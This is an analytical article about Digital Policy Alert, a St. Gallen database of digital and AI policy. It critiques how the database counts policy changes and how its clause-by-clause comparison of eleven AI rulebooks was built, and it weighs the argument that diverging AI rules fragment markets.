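# Digital Policy Alert: the St. Gallen tracker of global AI and digital rules

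## Where the tracker came from and what it counts as a policy change

Digital Policy Alert (DPA) is a public database of government action on the digital economy. It covers laws, regulations and enforcement cases on subjects such as data protection, online content, competition, tax and artificial intelligence (AI), and tracks each from first proposal to final outcome. The St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade (the St. Gallen Endowment), a Swiss non-profit foundation, runs the database. The database's staff also write reports from its records and have compared eleven AI rulebooks clause by clause.

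Most statistics about DPA are counts of "policy changes" or "events", and neither unit is quite what a newcomer would expect. A single law can count as three policy changes, and a bill that failed also counts as one.

### Origins in trade monitoring

DPA grew out of Global Trade Alert (GTA), a database of government measures that affect international trade. The economist Simon Evenett launched GTA in June 2009, amid fears that the financial crisis would push governments into protectionism. An institute at the University of St. Gallen housed it until 2020. On 25 November of that year, Evenett, the university and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation created the St. Gallen Endowment to give GTA a permanent home, according to the University of St.Gallen's *New Foundation created to take forward the work of the Global Trade* (2020). GTA's staff moved to the endowment, where Thomas Schmidheiny became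 chairman and Johannes Fritz chief executive.

The plan for a digital counterpart followed within months. In *Mapping Policies Affecting Digital Trade*, Evenett and Fritz (2021) argued that officials were writing rules for the digital economy with little evidence of what other governments were doing. They argued that this evidence was scarce because scholars gain little from years of data collection, officials at international organisations prefer quick results, and many governments do not cooperate with the few collection efforts that start.

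They had three earlier collections to learn from. An index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was based on 37 types of policy and had 143 entries from 2010 onwards. A Brussels think tank, the European Centre for International Political Economy, had logged more than 1,700 interventions in 64 jurisdictions by December 2017 and then, as far as Evenett and Fritz could tell, stopped. The US Trade Representative's annual reports yielded 116 foreign barriers, which largely reflected the complaints of influential American companies. The prominence of rules on data was the only pattern common to all three collections.

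All three worked from a fixed list of policy instruments, and Evenett and Fritz saw that a government wanting to shield local firms could choose an instrument that was not on the list. They proposed sorting policies by their attributes instead: whether a policy treats foreign and domestic firms alike, whether officials apply it transparently, whether it follows international best practice, and whether outsiders have a say while it is still a draft. With the journalist's questions (what, where, when, why, who) and a check on sources, they had more than 30 facts to collect about each intervention.

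The University of Zurich's *The Digital Policy Alert* dates the tracker's launch to April 2021. DPA's staff call the tracker the world's first public and independent repository of policy changes affecting the digital economy. Given its forerunners, that claim is more plausible for continuous tracking of every kind of change than for public databases in general.

Digital Policy Alert lists Fritz, who also heads the Endowment, as its managing director and Tommaso Giardini as associate director. Evenett is now a professor at IMD, a Swiss business school. His World Economic Forum profile names him as the founder of both GTA and DPA.

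The tracker's funding is only partly public. In 2020 the university's rector thanked the Max Schmidheiny Foundation for "very generous support" without naming a sum. Swiss law bars anyone from taking profits out of the Endowment. Digital Policy Alert accepts donations from the public and promises on its donation page to keep donor information confidential unless someone requests disclosure. In a 2026 newsletter, it also announced paid professional subscriptions and enterprise licences, starting in April. Evenett and Fritz had put great weight on a chronicler's reputation for neutrality, but outsiders have no list of donors to help them check it.

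### How a rule becomes an entry

*The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025; version of 17 February 2025) sets out the method. DPA sets its priorities partly by geography. It began with the G20 group of large economies and Europe and has since added other countries. Within each country it covers every branch of government, so a regulator's fine or a court's judgment can qualify as well as a statute.

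DPA relies on both software and people. Evenett and Fritz explained in 2021 that governments publish more and more on their websites and in official journals, where software can capture it, but that a specially trained team has to add the characteristics that make policies comparable. DPA's staff say that they collect, classify and personally review each new regulation. In *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert*, a talk to a research network of the UN's trade and development body, Giardini (2025) described a two-step review and a record based on official sources. Entries normally link to the original text, so readers can check DPA's summary.

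The classification has two parts. The first describes the authority that acts by its jurisdiction, branch of government, specific body, and whether it is national or subnational. The second describes the rule by its broad policy area (such as consumer protection), the policy instrument within that area (such as a user right), and the economic activity it governs.

This looks more like the fixed lists that Evenett and Fritz criticised than the scheme they proposed. DPA's entries on South Korea's AI law, for example, have no field for any of the four attributes, such as even-handedness or transparency. Even-handedness was still being tracked in some form in 2021. *How to improve digital economy regulation through increased transparency*, a World Economic Forum article by DPA's creators from December of that year, reported that fewer than 50 of the year's changes openly discriminated against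 foreign suppliers. It added that open discrimination is a poor guide to actual discrimination, because a government with no large platform of its own can easily claim to regulate platforms even-handedly.

### Policy changes and events

A policy change is one law, regulation or enforcement case, which DPA follows from proposal to outcome. The handbook also calls it an "intervention". An event is one dated step in a policy change, such as a bill's introduction, adoption or entry into force.

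The Faroe Islands make a compact example. For this jurisdiction, Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker*, the searchable form of the database, shows 17 events advancing four policy changes. The four are:

- the plan of the OECD and the G20 for taxing digital business;
- a paper by the International Monetary Fund on crypto assets;
- draft guidelines on digital platforms from UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency;
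- UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

None of them is a Faroese law. DPA lists an act of an international body under many territories, so the UNESCO recommendation also appears under Afghanistan, Albania, Algeria and others. Anyone who adds up country totals will therefore count the same text many times.

Four events is unusual for a single policy change. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker*, a directory listing last modified on 30 April 2026, gives 23,243 events and 12,806 policy changes for the whole database, or about 1.8 events per change. Many changes must therefore have only one event.

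### One Korean law, three policy changes

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a national framework law that merged 19 separate bills. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in fields such as energy supply, medical devices and nuclear materials. It also lets the government set ethics principles and promote voluntary certification, and creates new public bodies, including an AI safety institute. A parliamentary committee passed the bill on 17 December 2024, and the National Assembly adopted it on 26 December. It was signed on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a single entry in a rival collection of AI policies, describes the whole act and gives the same date for the Assembly's vote and the same month for entry into force.

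Digital Policy Alert lists at least three policy changes for a single South Korean act. *Republic of Korea* covers the act's design requirements, a second entry covers the authorities the act creates, and a third covers the rights it gives to users.

| Part of the act | Policy area | Economic activity | Events | Latest status shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design requirements | Design and testing standards | AI development | 3 | adopted |
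| AI authorities | Design and testing standards | cross-cutting | 4 | in force |
| User rights | Consumer protection | AI development | 4 | in force |

DPA counts events repeatedly in the same way. The Assembly voted once, on 26 December 2024, and DPA logged the vote three times, for design requirements, AI authorities and user rights. One statute thus accounts for three policy changes and eleven events. There should be twelve events, but in May 2026, four months after the law came into force, the entry on design requirements still ended with the signing and didn't record that step.

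In practice, DPA counts each type of requirement within a law as a separate policy change. A law with several types gets several entries, so DPA's total is not a count of laws. Separate entries let a researcher looking for user rights worldwide find Korea's without reading a whole statute on industrial policy and ministries.

### Dead bills, soft law, courts and states

California's AB 2930, which would have required tests of automated decision tools, failed when the legislature's session ended on 31 August 2024 before it had passed. Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected California Bill on Automated Decision Tools (AB 2930) including testing requirement* records the bill as a policy change with two events, introduction and rejection. This is reasonable for a tracker of the whole policy process, since other legislators can learn from a failed bill. But it means that some "policy changes" never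 became law, and readers can tell which ones only from the status field.

That field is not always right. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Technology (SB-11)* concerns another Californian bill, on AI and synthetic content. The legislature adopted it on 13 September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25*, 2025). In June 2026 DPA's entry still showed "adopted". The legislature did adopt the bill, but anyone who used that status to count California's AI laws would have included a bill that never became law. Together with the Korean lapse, this suggests that DPA is better at recording a bill's progress towards becoming law than what happens to it afterwards, though two entries can't establish how common the problem is.

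Digital Policy Alert also counts voluntary texts. The UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics is not binding, but the tracker classes it as a "design requirement", the same label it gives to part of the Korean act, and marks it "adopted". It also logs an African Union communiqué of April 2026 on AI, peace and security. Headline totals don't separate binding from non-binding policies or show implementation status, but the tracker's statistics pages let users filter by both.

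DPA records court rulings as events. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a monthly summary of DPA's records, reported that the EU's General Court had upheld the Commission's designation of the website Stripchat as a "very large online platform", which brings extra duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That ruling fits the definition of an event well because it is one more step in one company's case. A German referral from the same month fits less well. The Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's top court whether a social network that curates posts by algorithm still counts as a mere host. The answer will matter to every social network in the EU, but DPA logs the referral as a single event, just as it does the Stripchat ruling.

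DPA marks California's bills as "subnational" but names the United States of America as the implementer, so the American total can include state bills alongside federal ones. Comparing the United States with a country that legislates only at the national level makes sense only after filtering by level of government. One California entry, *Artificial Intelligence Bill (AB-2885)*, is fairly complete, with five events between February 2024 and the law's entry into force on 1 January 2025, but it labels the bill's introduction "adopted" and attributes the governor's signature to the "central government".

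### How many AI entries there are

There is no current total for AI alone, including in the April 2026 directory listing, and any figure would depend on how one searches. DPA files AI rules under its ordinary policy areas and tags many of them with the economic activity "ML and AI development" (ML stands for machine learning). A search for that activity would find two of the three Korean entries but miss the one on AI authorities, which DPA tagged "cross-cutting". California's AB 2885 has the same policy instrument as the missed entry but does carry the AI tag. A search for that instrument would find both AB 2885 and the Korean entry on AI authorities, but it would miss the Korean entry on user rights unless the researcher also searched for user rights and removed the results unrelated to AI.

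DPA has reported "over 600" AI developments, counting from January 2021 in one place and from January 2023 in another. The two statements could both be right, because "over 600" is only a minimum and the rush of AI bills came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An error in one of the dates would explain the discrepancy equally well. It is also unclear whether "developments" means policy changes or events, and the Korean act counts as three policy changes but eleven events. A yearly rate calculated from this number would therefore be unreliable.

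### What a rising count can show

DPA's totals have grown quickly, and so has the territory that it watches.

| Date | Policy changes | Coverage | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2021 | over 700 that year | G20 and Europe, nine areas of law | World Economic Forum |
| 2023 | over 3,800 | not stated | University of Zurich |
| February 2025 | not stated | over 50 markets, with eight African countries newly added | Fritz and Giardini |
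| July 2025 | over 10,000 | G20, EU, Switzerland, six Southeast Asian and eight African countries | Giardini |
| April 2026 | 12,806 | not stated | Civic Tech Field Guide |
| October 2026 | not stated | over 60 jurisdictions | Buza and Taha |

Some other published figures do not fit this series. The 2026 newsletter gives a figure of more than 23,000 "interventions". The handbook uses that word for policy changes, but the figure matches the number of events. An undated Digital Policy Alert page gives "over 16,000 policy changes" since 2021. The database grew by a little under 300 policy changes a month between July 2025 and April 2026, and at that pace it would not reach 16,000 until 2027. The page's figure may be an older count of events mislabeled as policy changes.

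Part of the growth comes from DPA itself. When it added Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya, Ethiopia, Egypt, Morocco and Algeria, it gained their existing rules without those governments doing anything new. The handbook's February 2025 update also introduced government access to data as a policy instrument, so a law that touches on it may now get one more entry than before. DPA's timelines start in January 2020, more than a year before the launch, so staff must have filled in the early part afterwards. They seem to add older events for later years too. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission (Establishment) Bill, 2025 (SB731)* records an event of February 2025 under the number 40795, while the Korean signing a month earlier has numbers around 26,200. If DPA numbers events in the order it enters them, it entered the February event long after it happened.

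Evenett and Fritz had seen in other datasets that an apparent trend can reflect how the data were collected. New measures in the Brussels think tank's database appear to drop off in 2019 and 2020 only because its staff assembled it in 2017 and 2018. The American reports show foreign barriers rising, which might reflect more barriers or more complaints from companies. They warned readers against taking that rise at face value, and the warning also applies to DPA.

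A careful researcher can still learn something from the trend by using a fixed set of instruments and of countries that DPA has covered since 2021, counting each policy change once by the date of its first event, and separating binding rules from the rest. If the count still rises, governments in those countries are probably doing more. Some doubt remains, because a government that starts to publish its drafts online will look busier than it did when it kept them private.

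None of the filters measures how much a policy change matters. Evenett and Fritz pointed out, when discussing their predecessors' counts, that one omnibus law may reach further than several narrow ones. For example, if Korea's National Assembly had passed its 19 bills one at a time, DPA would have logged at least 19 policy changes instead of a handful, for much the same body of law.

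## Comparing AI rules clause by clause: "The Anatomy of AI Rules"

DPA's staff compared eleven AI rulebooks by going through them paragraph by paragraph and labelling each provision, because a count of policy changes doesn't show what the rules require. The result, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* by Giardini and Fritz (2024), came out on 27 June 2024. Many of the numbers come from shorter articles published in the months around it.

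Giardini and Fritz used the OECD AI Principles as their framework for comparing AI rules. The OECD (2019) adopted these five broad, non-binding statements in May 2019, and 47 governments had endorsed them by mid-2024. They call for AI that promotes inclusive growth, respects human rights and fairness, is transparent and explainable, is robust and safe, and has people accountable for it. Governments can endorse all five and still write very different laws, and Giardini and Fritz wanted to find out how much those laws differ.

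### Eleven texts of unequal legal force

Giardini and Fritz call their sample the world's eleven most advanced AI rulebooks. The texts come from seven jurisdictions. A companion article, *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* by Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024), gives the texts' legal status as of July 2024.

| Jurisdiction | Texts | Status in July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
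| Argentina, Brazil, Canada, South Korea | one AI bill each | proposed |
| China | regulations on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI | in force |
| European Union | AI Act | just published, with duties to follow over several years |
| United States | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, Executive Order on AI, NIST Risk Management Framework | adopted, but not directly binding on firms |

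"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulator's term for the technology behind deepfakes. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American agency.

Only the three Chinese regulations already imposed duties on companies. DPA's staff mixed the texts deliberately. In *AI Transparency and Explainability*, Giardini and Fischer (2024) explain that they wanted a common language for rules of every legal kind and at every stage.

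The American executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 is on the border between binding and non-binding rules. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), another taxonomy of AI regulation, treats it as binding because developers of advanced models had to report the computing power they used in training. In IMD's *AI compliance is a strategy problem* (2024), Giardini described the order as an instruction to government agencies to draft rules. The disagreement may be about whether telling an agency to impose a duty on firms already binds those firms.

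### From paragraph to tag

DPA's coders tagged every provision with a regulatory requirement, meaning a type of obligation or right such as content watermarking, risk assessment or incident notification. They then matched each requirement to one of the OECD principles, as Fritz and Giardini (2024) explain in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*. The taxonomy also categorizes the parties that a rule regulates.

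A clause in the EU's AI Act obliges providers to mark synthetic images in a machine-readable format, and a clause in a Chinese regulation obliges them to add a label. Both clauses get the tag "content watermarking" and count towards transparency. In their *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) defend this with the duck test, arguing that provisions that do the same thing should have the same name, whatever their drafters called them.

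DPA has published several figures for the size of this list. The handbook's page gives 80, the June report 74, and the article on priorities "over 70". Fritz and Giardini wrote 70 in a piece for ProMarket, an online publication at the University of Chicago. The two lower figures look like roundings of 74. The 80 is harder to explain. It could be the size of an earlier version of the list, or of the full list if six items did not appear in any of the eleven texts.

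### What the rulebooks have in common

The coders applied the 74 requirements 744 times. Only data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation appeared in all seven jurisdictions. Over a third of the requirements appeared in just one or two. These figures come from *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* by Fritz and Giardini (2024), which also sorts the requirements into ten policy areas. Two, "regulatory compliance and transparency" and "design and testing standards", account for more than half of the 744 uses. Competition, intellectual property and labour law each serve only one OECD principle.

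Even the three shared requirements differ in substance. All eleven rulebooks require some disclosure of how an AI system works. Brazil's bill covers every AI system but requires little detail and sets no format. The EU's act covers only high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but it lists the information providers must disclose, which goes into a public registry.

How much overlap a study like this finds also depends on how finely it divides the rules. Most governments would share most of ten broad categories but almost none of a thousand narrow ones. The "only three of 74" finding therefore depends on how DPA divided these texts, and another team with a different list would have got a different number.

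The total of 744 must include repeats within single rulebooks. If DPA had counted each requirement only once per rulebook, the total could be at most 643, about a hundred fewer. The three universal requirements could appear in all eleven rulebooks, for a total of 33. At least 25 requirements appear in no more than two jurisdictions, which have at most six rulebooks between them (the Chinese and American ones), so these could add 150. The other 46 are each missing from at least one jurisdiction, so they could appear in at most ten rulebooks and add 460. A law that states the same duty several times, for different companies or situations, can therefore count for more in the results than a shorter law with the same effect.

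### What governments seem to prioritise

DPA also calculated how each jurisdiction's requirements divide among the five principles.

| Principle | Share of requirements |
| --- | --- |
| Accountability | over 40 percent in the EU, over 30 percent in the United States |
| Fairness | over 30 percent in China, 15 percent in the EU |
| Safety | about 20 percent across jurisdictions |
| Transparency | about 25 percent in Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea, 15 percent in China and the EU, under 10 percent in the United States |
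| Inclusive growth | slightly over 10 percent in the United States, the highest share |

Fritz and Giardini read these shares as priorities and conclude that accountability matters to every government. A revision by DPA itself gives reason to doubt this.

In May 2024 the OECD updated its principles and, among other changes, moved risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. In response, DPA reassigned five risk-related requirements (assessment, disclosure, management, monitoring and notification) to accountability, and matched data security and incident notification to safety. Giardini and Fritz (2024) report in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* that this raised accountability by 8 percent to a total of 32 percent, and by 16 percent in Canada and the United States. Safety fell by 7 percent overall and by 19 percent in Canada.

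No government had changed its rules. If the figures are percentage points, as the wording suggests, the American share for accountability roughly doubled because the OECD changed which heading covers risk management. The shares are a fair summary of how the texts fit the OECD's headings, but weak evidence of what any government cares about most.

The figures are also shares of a total, so they don't show how much a government demands. The EU could have more transparency rules than Brazil but devote a smaller share of a longer text to them. The figures don't measure strictness either, because an outright ban and a recommendation in a voluntary American framework each count as one requirement.

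### Three layers of divergence

The June report describes divergence on three layers. Governments give different weight to the five principles. When they pursue the same principle, they impose different requirements. And when they impose the same requirement, the details differ. (In the May article on policy areas, the second layer was the choice of policy area and the third the choice of requirement, so the two versions don't line up.)

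Fritz and Giardini work through the three layers in their ProMarket article by comparing how China and the EU regulate fairness:

- **Weight.** China devotes over 30 percent of its requirements to fairness and the EU 15 percent. The EU puts over 40 percent into accountability.
- **Choice of requirement.** Both demand non-discrimination and data protection. China adds content moderation, and the EU adds human oversight.
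- **Detail.** On non-discrimination, China tells providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content and tells providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU bans some practices altogether, such as social scoring, and makes providers of high-risk systems guard against biased training data and keep monitoring for discrimination.

The third comparison is the most informative, because a company could act on it. The first is the least reliable. China's high score for fairness is based partly on its content moderation rules, and Giardini noted in the IMD article that Chinese providers must make sure AI output adheres to government values. If DPA tagged that duty as content moderation, as its categories suggest, then state control of speech contributes to China's top score on a principle that the OECD now calls "respect for the rule of law, human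 rights and democratic values".

A simpler explanation for the EU's low score is that DPA coded the AI Act but not the EU's general data protection law. That law also applies to AI, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* lists it among the laws that the AI Act complements. European lawmakers had less need to write data protection into the AI Act because a separate law already covered it. A comparison of whole legal systems might well show a smaller gap with China.

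### Watermarking: one tag, three kinds of rule

Watermarking is the clearest example of the third layer. Giardini and colleagues found requirements with this tag in all three Chinese regulations, the EU's AI Act and the American executive order.

China generally requires providers to add a watermark that does not interfere with the content. If the content could confuse or mislead the public, stricter rules apply to the watermark's visibility and placement.

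The EU splits the task between providers and deployers. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must also disclose that text is artificially generated if they publish it to inform people on matters of public interest.

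The American order required nothing of this kind from companies, but it directed the Secretary of Commerce and the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, to draft a report and guidance on the subject.

A single tag thus covers visible labels for people, machine-readable marks for software and tasks for two government offices. The first two differ for an engineer, but they are compatible because one image can carry both a visible label and a hidden mark. The American text instead assigns tasks to the government offices, so counting it as a watermarking requirement makes the three jurisdictions look more alike than they were. If DPA had used separate tags for visible labels and machine-readable marks, part of this third-layer difference would have appeared in the second layer. The differences in the legal texts are real, but DPA chose where to draw the boundary between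 the two layers.

The same article describes similar differences in the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. China's rule applies to recommendation algorithms, South Korea's bill to high-risk systems and Brazil's bill to systems that interact with people. The EU's act covers high-risk systems and any others that interact with people. The American Blueprint has the widest scope, covering all automated systems, but compliance is voluntary.

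### Checks before release

A second follow-up paper, *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024), compares five types of requirement: system safety, data security, prohibition, testing, and a combined category of registration, authorisation and licensing. A company would want to see registration separately from authorisation and licensing, since filing a form is much easier than waiting for permission.

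China, the EU and the United States all wanted AI systems checked before public release, but they applied the checks to different systems. China requires developers of generative AI to register their models and carry out a security assessment before release, according to *Comparing Apples to Oranges*. The EU requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's standards, for high-risk uses. The American order called for safety tests and reports on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

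The same chatbot could therefore need registration in China because it generates text, need no conformity assessment in the EU because nobody uses it for a high-risk purpose, and fall under the American order only if its training was large enough. A table that only marked all three jurisdictions as requiring checks would miss these differences, which are the best argument for DPA's decision to follow its counts with written comparisons.

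### A different way to compare

Tagging legal text takes judgement, since one coder might file a clause under risk management and another under risk monitoring. Researchers often have two people code the same text separately and report how often they agree. DPA calls the analysis rigorous in its online summaries of the study but gives no such figure there. It does publish the tagged texts through its CLaiRK tools, so readers can check individual tags.

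*Comparing Apples to Oranges* examines many of the same texts in a different way, using eleven broad questions, such as who enforces the rules, what sanctions apply and whether civil society had a say. It covers one text each from the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil. Its researchers left out features that took a lot of judgment to measure. They interviewed regulators and independent experts, and met regularly to resolve discrepancies in the coding.

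That design makes up for some of DPA's weaknesses. The questions on fines, criminal charges and outside audits give a better indication of strictness than a count of provisions does. The paper also excludes voluntary guidance, because people who mistake it for law may believe they have protections that they lack. That standard would exclude two of DPA's eleven texts, the American Blueprint and the NIST framework. But the paper kept the Canadian and Brazilian bills, although neither was law. Its eleven questions are also too few to cover details an engineer would need, such as where a watermark has to go.

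The two methods also group countries differently. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* groups the EU, Canada and Brazil together because they sort AI uses by risk or impact, while China and the United States focus on particular technologies. In DPA's figures for transparency, Brazil and Canada are grouped with Argentina and South Korea, and the EU has the same share as China. The first grouping is based on how laws are structured and the second on what they contain. Both are valid, but they give different impressions of whether Brazil has copied the EU.

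### What became of the eleven texts

Much of the sample is now out of date. Canada's bill died when Parliament's session ended, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*. President Trump rescinded the American executive order in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Giardini had warned in the IMD article five months earlier that the order's future depended on the election.

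South Korea passed its AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills and so differs from the single proposal that DPA coded in 2024. Brazil's Senate approved the country's AI bill, which was still before the lower house in May 2026.

The EU's AI Act has changed too. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a proposal to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm White & Case reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed in 2026. The watermarking comparison also needs an update, because China has since brought into force separate rules on labelling AI-generated content.

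These changes could shift the headline results in either direction. Removing Canada could only raise the number of requirements common to every jurisdiction or leave it unchanged, because fewer governments would have to share them. South Korea's final act might add shared requirements or remove some. The Activity Tracker followed the Korean act as it became law, but DPA does not appear to have recoded the 2024 comparison. Its companion articles have a revision note dated 25 June 2024 for the OECD's update, but none for the later changes in the law. The published shares still include Canada's lapsed bill and the revoked American order.

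## Do diverging rules split the AI market? The argument for interoperability

The people behind DPA argue that governments are splitting the digital economy by writing rules without regard to one another. They made the case for digital policy as a whole in 2022 and applied it to AI two years later. It turns on three terms that are easy to confuse:

- **Divergence** is a difference between the rules of different jurisdictions. Two countries might both make companies report data breaches but set different deadlines.
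- **Fragmentation** is the splitting of a global market into national or regional ones. A law that makes companies keep data inside the country does this directly.
- **Interoperability** is the ability of different rules to work together, so that a firm can satisfy several without starting afresh for each. The EU, for instance, recognises some foreign privacy laws as adequate.

Diverging rules can fragment markets, but they don't have to. *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination* (Evenett, Fritz and Giardini, 2023) describes three ways it could happen. Complying with many rulebooks may cost a firm more than a market is worth. A rule may threaten a firm's business model, as caps on app-store commissions do. Or a firm may not know what a rule means and stay out of the market rather than risk breaking it.

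This can all happen even when a government treats foreigners no worse than locals, so trade law offers little help. The World Trade Organization (WTO) services agreement restricts discrimination, but applying an unusual privacy law equally to everyone isn't discrimination.

### The 2022 report

*Emergent Digital Fragmentation* (Evenett and Fritz, 2022) drew on more than 15,000 government measures recorded by DPA and GTA, covering the whole supply chain from rare-earth mining through semiconductors to online platforms. Evenett and Fritz wrote that policymakers were "flying blind", because the last full inventory of digital policy was four years old and no official body had a global mandate to keep one.

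Evenett and Fritz, in *The perils of unilateralism*, summarise the main findings:

- G20 and European governments had taken 1,731 legal and regulatory steps since the start of 2020. The quarterly number rose from 71 in early 2020 to 217 in early 2022.
- Rules on data and online content were moving apart, with China, the EU, India, Russia and the United States each taking a different direction on data.
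- A third of global trade in digital goods faced barriers to market access.
- Governments were competing with subsidies, above all for semiconductors.

DPA's staff added the records for early 2020 after the tracker's launch, which may explain some of the threefold rise. A bigger problem for the later AI argument is that regulation made up only about a ninth of the 15,000 measures. Evenett and Fritz cite trade and investment barriers as evidence that fragmentation is already happening, but they say only that diverging regulation raises the risk of it.

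### The argument applied to AI

In their ProMarket article, Fritz and Giardini report that DPA logged over 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in one year. They object to the lack of coordination, not to the pace. They argue that governments share broad aims but write different rules, which raises compliance costs, most of all for small firms, and leads some firms to leave markets or never enter them. In their view, this harms innovation and competition and defeats the rules' own aims.

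They also say that governments are still in "blind flight". That claim was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, point to an OECD collection of AI policies from more than 80 countries, and DPA's database has also grown, though officials may not read either.

### Do governments want the same things?

Fritz and Giardini cite the many governments that have endorsed the OECD AI Principles as their evidence of shared aims. But endorsing a broad text commits a government to little, and even broad texts have become harder to agree on. Crum (2025) notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* that China and every EU member backed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, while the United States and Britain declined to sign.

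Some rules also differ because their aims differ. China's duty to keep AI output in line with government values, for example, has a different purpose from a European fairness rule. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) treats the Chinese and South Korean approaches as distinct from the EU's, and contrasts all three with the move toward deregulation in the United States.

Fritz and Giardini accept that competing interests and values make some divergence inevitable. Their argument depends on shared aims only in the areas where they want governments to align. Tanner and colleagues' summary of an April 2026 meeting on AI cooperation offers some evidence of such aims. Participants thought most divergence came from language and infrastructure rather than underlying goals. One speaker added that governments heading the same way at different speeds can look further apart than they are.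 However, people who attend a forum on cooperation are probably more inclined than most to see common ground.

### What does divergence cost?

Evenett and colleagues cite an official British estimate that new content moderation duties in the Online Safety Bill would cost the riskiest platforms 7.5 percent of turnover and other platforms 1.9 percent, the most concrete figures in the Endowment's case. They ask what would happen if several countries followed Britain's example.

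These figures measure the cost of one country's law, which covers online content rather than AI. The cost of divergence is the extra amount a firm pays to meet five different laws instead of five identical ones, which the British estimate doesn't measure. If other countries copied the law exactly, there would be no divergence, but firms would still have to pay for moderation.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly testimony. Some participants at the April meeting said that reconciling overlapping duties takes effort away from improving safety practices, and that smaller organisations and public bodies suffer most. *When AI Rules Diverge* similarly argues that mid-sized companies must limit where they operate or accept legal risk, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible because a legal review costs much the same however many customers a firm has. A small firm that sells only at home does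 not face the problem until it tries to expand abroad.

Crum's work suggests a reason to expect lower costs. A social network loses much of its value if its owner splits it by country, but developers can adapt many AI applications to each market, and many phone apps already come in national versions. The underlying models are harder to adapt this way. If data can't leave a country, a developer may have to train on less of it or maintain systems in several places. A company that can easily make a separate version for Europe can also more easily withhold the product there.

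### Why Meta, Apple and OpenAI held back

Fritz and Giardini give four examples of the AI market already splitting. Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU, Apple said it would not bring its AI there, Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store, and OpenAI "fully exited" China.

**Meta**'s obstacle was the EU's general data protection law. Meta told Ireland's privacy regulator in March 2024 that it planned to train its model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It paused in June after the regulator raised concerns, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The regulator then asked for a common European opinion on how the law applies to AI models, and received it in December. Meta added clearer notices, an easier objection form and filters on the data, and planned to start training on 27 May 2025. Its assistant had already launched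 in the EU that March, Euronews (2025) reported.

This was a case of legal uncertainty, one of the three routes in the 2023 essay. It offers some support for coordination, because Meta revised its plans after Europe's regulators agreed on a common interpretation. But the regulators were agreeing on how to apply a single European law, without having to reconcile it with American or Chinese rules.

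DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* reported in 2024 that Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that makes the largest platforms open their systems to rivals. (The DMA also uses the term "interoperability", but for software that works together, not laws.) The features launched in the United States in October 2024 and came to European iPhones in April 2025. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence Is Coming to the E.U. In April* notes that Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish at the same time, so people waiting for those languages lost little. Europeans willing to use the English version waited about six months.

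The dispute returned in June 2026. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for releasing its new assistant on European iPhones and iPads. It had offered to phase in an intermediary system for rival assistants over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the DMA prohibits new products and that Apple had merely asked for an exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (2026) reported that Apple's chief executive and the EU's technology commissioner discussed the matter on 30 June. The two sides' accounts still conflicted in mid-August, according to Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026).

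Apple did plan to offer the same assistant in the EU on its Mac computers, watches and headsets, as The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) explains. Those devices are not covered by the DMA's duties to rivals, which apply to the iPhone and iPad operating systems. If differences between AI laws were keeping the assistant out of Europe, they should have kept it off the Mac there as well.

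The example of Apple in China fits the thesis better, because Fritz and Giardini trace the removal of the apps to new Chinese rules on AI. The problem persists, and The Next Web reports that Siri AI will be missing from China too while Apple works through the country's requirements. Even so, a firm that operated only in China would need the same approval.

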